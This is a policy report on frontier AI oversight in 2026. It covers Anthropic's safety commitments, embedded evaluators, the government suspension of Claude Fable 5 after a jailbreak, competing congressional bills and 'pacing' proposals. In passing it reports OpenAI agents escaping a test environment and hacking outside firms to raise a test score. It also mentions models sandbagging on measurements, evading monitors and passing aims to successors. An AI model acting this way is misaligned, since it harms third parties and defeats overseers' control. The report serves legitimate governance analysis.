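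Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats or suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research, closer study of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one related goal in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

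Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress unless its security was strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. The current policy lists similar security only as a recommendation for the industry.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model, which had been planned for November, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei described this as a step towards a higher standard, not a response to an incident. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, so the company can also decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

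On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signers wanted AI development to go faster, so the signatures are poor evidence of support for a pause. The charge about racing is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic had just forecast the acceleration it warned about. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI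 safely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often give outside testers limited access to models, little information and not much time. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

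| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration study, August to October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Their own conclusions | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Systems much like those open to Anthropic's own risk teams | Assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, without prior approval | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
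| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced in November | Material within an agreed scope | Independent findings, though OpenAI may ask for a delay | Confidential information |

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. That danger is real, but limits on redaction matter because readers have to trust METR's judgement when they cannot see the evidence.

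The newer arrangement should require less trust in Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they may also describe what Anthropic has removed and dispute its reasons. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess.

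METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It needs their permission to see anything confidential. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Outside review has already improved the public record. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone. METR (2026) had also reviewed the February risk report and updated that review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

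These arrangements change who measures the risk but not who decides how to respond. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. If their case depends heavily on the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it. METR has no vote at any stage. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can restrict what a bank does. METR can publish its objections, but only Anthropic or a government with the legal power to intervene can stop the model.

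## Government power to stop an AI model: the June 2026 suspension and the bills that followed

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading AI model three days after its release. The model came back 19 days later with a new safeguard. The government did not publish the standard that the model had failed or the one it later met. Members of Congress and AI companies have since proposed rules on who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long.

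### A voluntary review

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

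The order specifies no response if a model does badly in these tests. It also bars reading its testing provisions as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification could let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but noted the substantial machinery it created.

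The bar on licensing applied only to the order's own provisions on AI testing. Another clause preserved every power agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power to require a licence before foreigners may receive a sensitive technology. The order also gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### The suspension

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
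| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic turns both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The directive covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off all users. A second letter allowed the partial release in late June. Tech Policy Press reports that this letter removed the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign staff.

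The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and that, in one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department's letter contained no such details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence, though it had seen a report it believed was the basis for the directive.

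Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. This is good evidence that the technique added little danger, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic's first statement had also left out the exploit code.

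The comparison does not fully resolve the government's worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If one prompt got past Fable 5's safeguards, a cleverer one might unlock those abilities. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It had also set its filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would expose only tasks unlikely to do damage.

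### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying. A usable standard would still have to specify how many attempts testers should make and how harmful an answer must be to count as a failure.

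The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a suspension.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for official testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. The scale could supply the missing trigger if companies and governments agreed on the score at which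 each must act. So far Anthropic has promised an immediate response only to jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

Nobody in government gave a comparable account of why the controls ended. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The classified tests are unlikely to have supplied a settled standard, since officials had until 1 August to develop them. Even once developed, the tests required by the order would cover what a model can do, whereas the dispute was about how well its safeguards held.

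### The arguments over the suspension

Officials feared that hostile users would bypass the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the legal case for acting. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a leading AI model has both civilian and military uses. Speed also mattered because the government could lift a mistaken suspension within weeks but could not undo a successful cyberattack. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

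But export controls were a poor tool for this danger. A ban on foreign users would have left American criminals free to use the same technique. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only on physical goods that officials can track, which rules out software. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

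Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. That argument is strong against a rule requiring perfect safeguards, but weaker against one that applies only to models with exceptional hacking abilities, which is roughly how Anthropic had described Mythos. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus joked that the company had described its product as "a munition in every press release" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

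Some observers suspected a political motive. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That suggests a wider concern about hacking, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

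The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes drug-style approval for AI but thought a formal process would at least come with published reasons, appeals and oversight by Congress. It also predicted that the government would retaliate against companies that skipped the voluntary tests. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the release, so the June case does not support that prediction, but it does show that a company could cooperate and still not know what result would lead to a suspension.

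### How far courts can review export controls

A company has few ways to challenge such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary law of judicial review. The department therefore does not have to satisfy a court that it weighed the evidence reasonably, as the highway safety agency had to when it repealed its airbag rule. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department can also tell a company privately that it needs a licence. It has often done this for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

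Companies can still argue that an order exceeds the department's legal powers, but they rarely win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged restrictions imposed over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court refused to block the restrictions, ruling that it could hear such a claim only if the department had plainly violated the law.

Anthropic might have had a better case than the textile company. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the June letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter restricted people of every foreign nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies, which looks like a closer fit. An exemption for widely distributed software plausibly covered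 the models, according to the essay. A court might have disagreed, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not download it.

Courts can also hear claims that an order violates the Constitution. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export controls on encryption code restricted free speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question remains unsettled. Even a strong claim could take months to win, and Anthropic got its models back sooner by negotiating.

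### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI developers to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry and that its methods were adequate.

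At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. It would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, so lenient verifiers could win more business. The government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

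Safeguards are good enough under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

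If the danger is imminent, the verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new written finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

| Part | June suspension | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
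|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Not published | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same harms, from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control |
| Who measures | Amazon, then officials and Anthropic | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Trigger | Not published | The commerce secretary decides that the risk is imminent | A judge accepts that the risk is imminent |
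| Response | Licence required for foreign access | Order to suspend or restrict the model | Court order to suspend the model |
| Default | Controls continue until officials lift them | The model stays available, and orders expire | The model stays available |
| Override | Officials can grant exceptions | The secretary can decline to act | The department can decline to go to court |

The secretary would not have to act on a verifier's warning, or publish reasons for ignoring it. Since American courts presume that they can't review a failure to enforce the law, a secretary under pressure could choose not to act. Congress could fix this by requiring a signed public explanation, as the nuclear regulator does when it departs from its matrix.

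The bill is also weak on dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer must answer the report and publish a redacted copy, but the bill sets no fine for failing to fix the problem. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

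If the act had been in force in June, the secretary could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and courts could review it before a final order only on constitutional grounds. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, the secretary would have had until 12 July to decide, 12 days after the actual controls ended.

But the secretary would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. To keep the model offline after 19 July, the secretary would also have needed a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's evidence, as Anthropic describes it, falls far short of supporting that finding.

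Anthropic's comparison with other models might have counted for less under the bill than the company expected. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival AI model would not count as a source. Another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and help from rivals' models might count as publicly available. Congress should settle whether rivals' models count. Counting them would make each risky release easier to defend after the last, but excluding them could let the government stop one model for doing what its rivals already do.

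The act would also be the only way for any part of the government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by citing a different ground, such as the military-intelligence rule used in June.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill (summarized in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

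Under this bill, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale in June. The government would have had to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of other models. A judge would have been a useful check on a decision based on thin evidence. But if a jailbreak were truly dangerous, the time spent persuading the judge could matter a great deal. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary restrictions that would end unless a court upheld them.

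The framework also included stronger options than the draft, as Politico described it. One would let an agency seek a ban on a developer's further releases if required evaluations were missing, which would give companies a reason to finish them. Another would allow action against a "significant" risk of catastrophe, even if it was not imminent. The framework covered automated AI research, the subject of the threshold that Anthropic met in November, but the reported grounds for suspension do not include such research.

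Anthropic had an obvious interest in these choices, because it had just lost its newest models for 19 days and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The bill would also override some state AI laws, including California's, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cato, which the bill would not regulate, also wants more checks on officials, so Anthropic's interest does not make its argument for involving a judge wrong.

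### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who also has a commercial interest as head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose tests would be voluntary until they had proved sound. The trigger and response would be postponed until then. This caution makes sense because developers could easily game a bad test.

In June, such a body could have repeated Amazon's experiment on Fable 5 and its rivals and published the results, giving both sides better evidence. But during its voluntary phase it could not have kept Fable 5 off the market, and the Commerce Department would still have had its export controls.

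Someone would also have to decide when the tests were sound. Companies that preferred voluntary testing could keep finding faults with the tests, and the condition could become as hard to meet as England's demand for "compelling new evidence" on fracking. A clearer condition might be that the tests detect 90% of a set of jailbreaks that outside experts have found and kept secret. Congress could also set a deadline for deciding what to do if the tests still failed to meet the condition.

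### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, companies can release a model without first proving that it is safe. An "FDA for AI" would require that proof before release. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit the most advanced models badly.

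The product is hard to define because developers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards. For example, a regulator that approved only the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have missed the main difference between them. Several companies may also share responsibility if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it to the public.

Carpenter and Ezell also argue that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some harms from AI. Researchers can count deaths or heart attacks among patients in a drug trial, but they cannot safely run a trial to count catastrophes. AI can also harm people who did not choose to use it. A drug mostly affects the patient who takes it, whereas a stolen model could help attackers anywhere, even before the developer has applied for approval.

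The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these objections. Verifiers would examine a developer's safeguards, management and internal use of its models, as well as the models themselves. An emergency order would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes.

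Uncertainty about catastrophes is harder to handle, because a verifier has to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh risks that nobody can calculate, and the bill doesn't explain how. Supporters of approval could fairly reply that this uncertainty is a reason to demand evidence before release, since nobody can recall copies of a model once outsiders have downloaded it. Carpenter and Ezell themselves think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. A regulator could start by requiring approval only for the abilities it can test well, such as hacking, and leave other risks to reporting and emergency powers.

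### The bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees on the day they introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

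By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which would override state laws only where they are less strict. It would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to have this work audited. Trahan may have more influence after Democrats take control of Congress in January. But any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

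Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were preparing another safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which summarizes reporting by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their models' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models.

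A separate House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress would have to reconcile this bill with the FRONTIER Act, which reserves emergency orders for the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June.

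## Plans to set the pace of AI development by measured risk

The emergency powers in these bills would let officials stop a model that a company has already built. Other proposals would take effect earlier, slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, which supporters call "pacing". Companies would keep training models but would spend longer studying each one and strengthening its safeguards before building the next.

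Alaga and Schuett of GovAI set out an early plan of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. They could all resume after meeting safety thresholds. The pauses could be voluntary, contractual or required by law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, a problem that came up again in 2026.

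### The employees' statement and Amodei's essays

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

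A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signers asked for the means to slow down if necessary, so signing did not necessarily mean wanting to slow down immediately.

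Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further that September and called for slower progress now. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. Amodei thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

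Companies would find it hard to arrange this among themselves. Each might slow down if its rivals did too, but would lose customers by doing so alone. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A common limit on the pace of development does tend to protect whoever is ahead, but that is a stronger reason to have someone outside the industry set the limit than to reject it altogether.

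In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would do so, which he called "an early outline". Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
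- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Once a model's capabilities passed set thresholds, a company could not train or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work, and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The wait would end on schedule whatever researchers had learned about the model, unless someone extended it, so the default would favour the company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could do so. The thresholds in the last principle would bind companies more tightly, since a company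 would have to show progress on safety before continuing.

Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* thought the plan was too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, its October draft, included none of them. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

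### Computing power, old models and a pause

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, had published more specific options in August. *How to pace the US frontier* took about a week to produce, and the group calls its proposals tentative. The proposals aim to reduce existential risk, by which the group means the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity or wipes it out.

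| Option | Rule for each company | What outsiders must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all computing power to serve outside customers | That no training is going on |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | What the chips are doing |
| Age limit | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Which models are helping researchers |
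| Risk cap | Keep existential risk below, for example, 1% a month | How dangerous the company's work is |

The authors see the pause as a stopgap. They would then choose either the shares of computing power or the age limit, and move to the risk cap once the government was ready to run it.

Suppose a company has a million AI chips. Under the shares rule, it would use 700,000 to answer customers' requests and 250,000 for safety research, leaving 50,000 for making its models more capable. It would keep most of its revenue, which makes the rule easier to accept than a pause. The company could cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

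Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable. The plan would require companies to publish the code and results, rather than ask auditors to separate safety work from capabilities work. A company that disguised ordinary development as safety work would then be funding discoveries that its rivals could use for free. But it might also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The plan proposes starting with a 5% share for published safety work and raising it as it becomes clearer how much companies need to keep secret. It assumes that even at a 25% share, safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent on them directly.

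Limiting the share of computing power a company uses for capabilities work also doesn't limit the total amount. If a company now uses half its computing power for this work, a 5% limit would cut the work to a tenth of its present scale. But if the company's stock of chips tripled every year, the work would return to its present scale in a little over two years. The authors propose that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares. A company might respond by training its models to do badly on those measurements. The authors think auditors could catch this, for example by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see what it can really do.

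The age limit resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer. If a company finished a better model every three months, its researchers would always be using one three versions behind the newest, compared with one version behind under a 90-day wait. The rule matters most if AI is greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that it is have little reason to object. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post objected that companies could argue over when training had ended, and that powerful models might accumulate without anyone learning how they behave in real use.

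### Why the authors prefer a cap on risk

Under the risk cap, several outside organisations would work inside each company and estimate the existential risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below the limit.

The authors prefer a cap on assessed risk in principle because speed is only a proxy for danger. Regulating shares of computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models themselves can help with safety research. A cap also rewards precautions unrelated to speed. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down would help a little, but withdrawing the model would help far more and would lower the company's assessed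 risk. A company could also choose a safer training method that needed ten times the computing power, and a company with strong evidence of safety could move faster.

However, the authors think a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the cap more easily. An auditor who counts chips can prove that a company broke the rule. If an assessor puts one company's risk at 0.8% and its rival's at 1.2%, it is hard to show that the difference came from political pressure or a bribe. Companies would also push assessors towards low estimates. Assessors who look only at the next few months may give companies little reason to pay for safety research that takes years.

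The danger of abuse is a good reason to start with computing power, especially after officials suspended Fable 5 without a published standard. But the paper goes too far in claiming that a government could not use shares of computing power to punish one company. A research company with nothing to sell could not use 70% of its chips to serve customers, so officials could hurt it by setting the required share that high.

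### What 1% a month adds up to

The cap of 1% comes from an example in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period is 75%, and a cap could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, this would allow each an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

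The arithmetic is correct over a period of about 17 months. Three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months, each with a 99% chance of avoiding a takeover. The chance of avoiding one every time is 0.99⁵¹, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance of a takeover. By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months equals about 2.5% a month for each company, so the 1% cap would cut the monthly risk by 60%.

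But pacing is supposed to make this period longer, by an amount the paper does not specify. If it added a year to the 18 months, three companies at the cap would create a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a cap of just under 0.6% a month. A slower pace therefore reduces the overall danger only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows.

The calculation also treats the companies' failures as independent. But the companies use similar methods, so a hidden flaw in one company's models may also be present in the others'. In the extreme case, where all three fail together or not at all, the total after 17 months would be about 16%.

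All these figures rest on the judgement of a few forecasters, who say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. There is no record of takeovers to count, and even if none occurred, three companies would need to operate for more than eight years to show with 95% confidence that the monthly risk was below 1%. Assessors could count smaller warnings, such as models trying to escape monitoring, much as aviation regulators count single engine failures. But nobody knows how many such warnings to expect for each catastrophe. METR's existing risk reports contain no numerical estimates of the kind the cap would need.

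They also call 1% "enormously high" and note that the FAA limits the chance of a catastrophic failure on an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. They propose what they think the United States could achieve alone and do not claim that the risk would be acceptable.

### AI 2040 and its critics

The AI Futures Project would rather slow development everywhere at once. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to make AI research public and let each other see how they use their computing power. Each country can also destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war.

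Critics have objected that the plan contains no procedures for deciding what to allow. Suppose Chinese officials think an American training method is dangerous and American officials disagree. In the scenario, countries settle such disputes by bargaining, and the most powerful countries have the most influence. If bargaining fails, the only remedy the plan describes in detail is destroying computing power that both economies depend on. A government would want to know what steps came before that. It might also fear that a rival whose economy relied less on AI would threaten such destruction in an unrelated dispute.

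Another objection is that officials will explain alarms away. A radar station can show that a missile is in the air, but evidence that an AI system is escaping control would probably divide the experts. If a model tried to copy itself to another computer, a government that wanted to continue development could blame a badly designed test. The delayed inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor makes this plausible. In its domestic proposals, the AI Futures Project recognises a related danger, that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everybody agrees it has automated software engineering.

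AI 2040 replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. It argued that even if governments judged each case as it arose, open research and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present. That comparison is convincing, because companies now do most of this research in secret and outsiders often learn of a danger late. But it does not answer the worry that governments would refuse to sign without agreed procedures. Open research also leaves officials free to read an alarming result and do nothing.

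Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, responded to Amodei's second essay by arguing that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They argued that companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument also counts against the risk cap, which depends on assessors making that judgement reliably.

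### What a binding version would have to name

A law that tied the pace of development to measured risk would have to set the tests in advance and keep some of them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would also have to state how a result affects the risk estimate. If a model evaded its monitors in 3% of trials, one assessor might double the estimate and another might leave it unchanged, unless they had agreed on a method beforehand.

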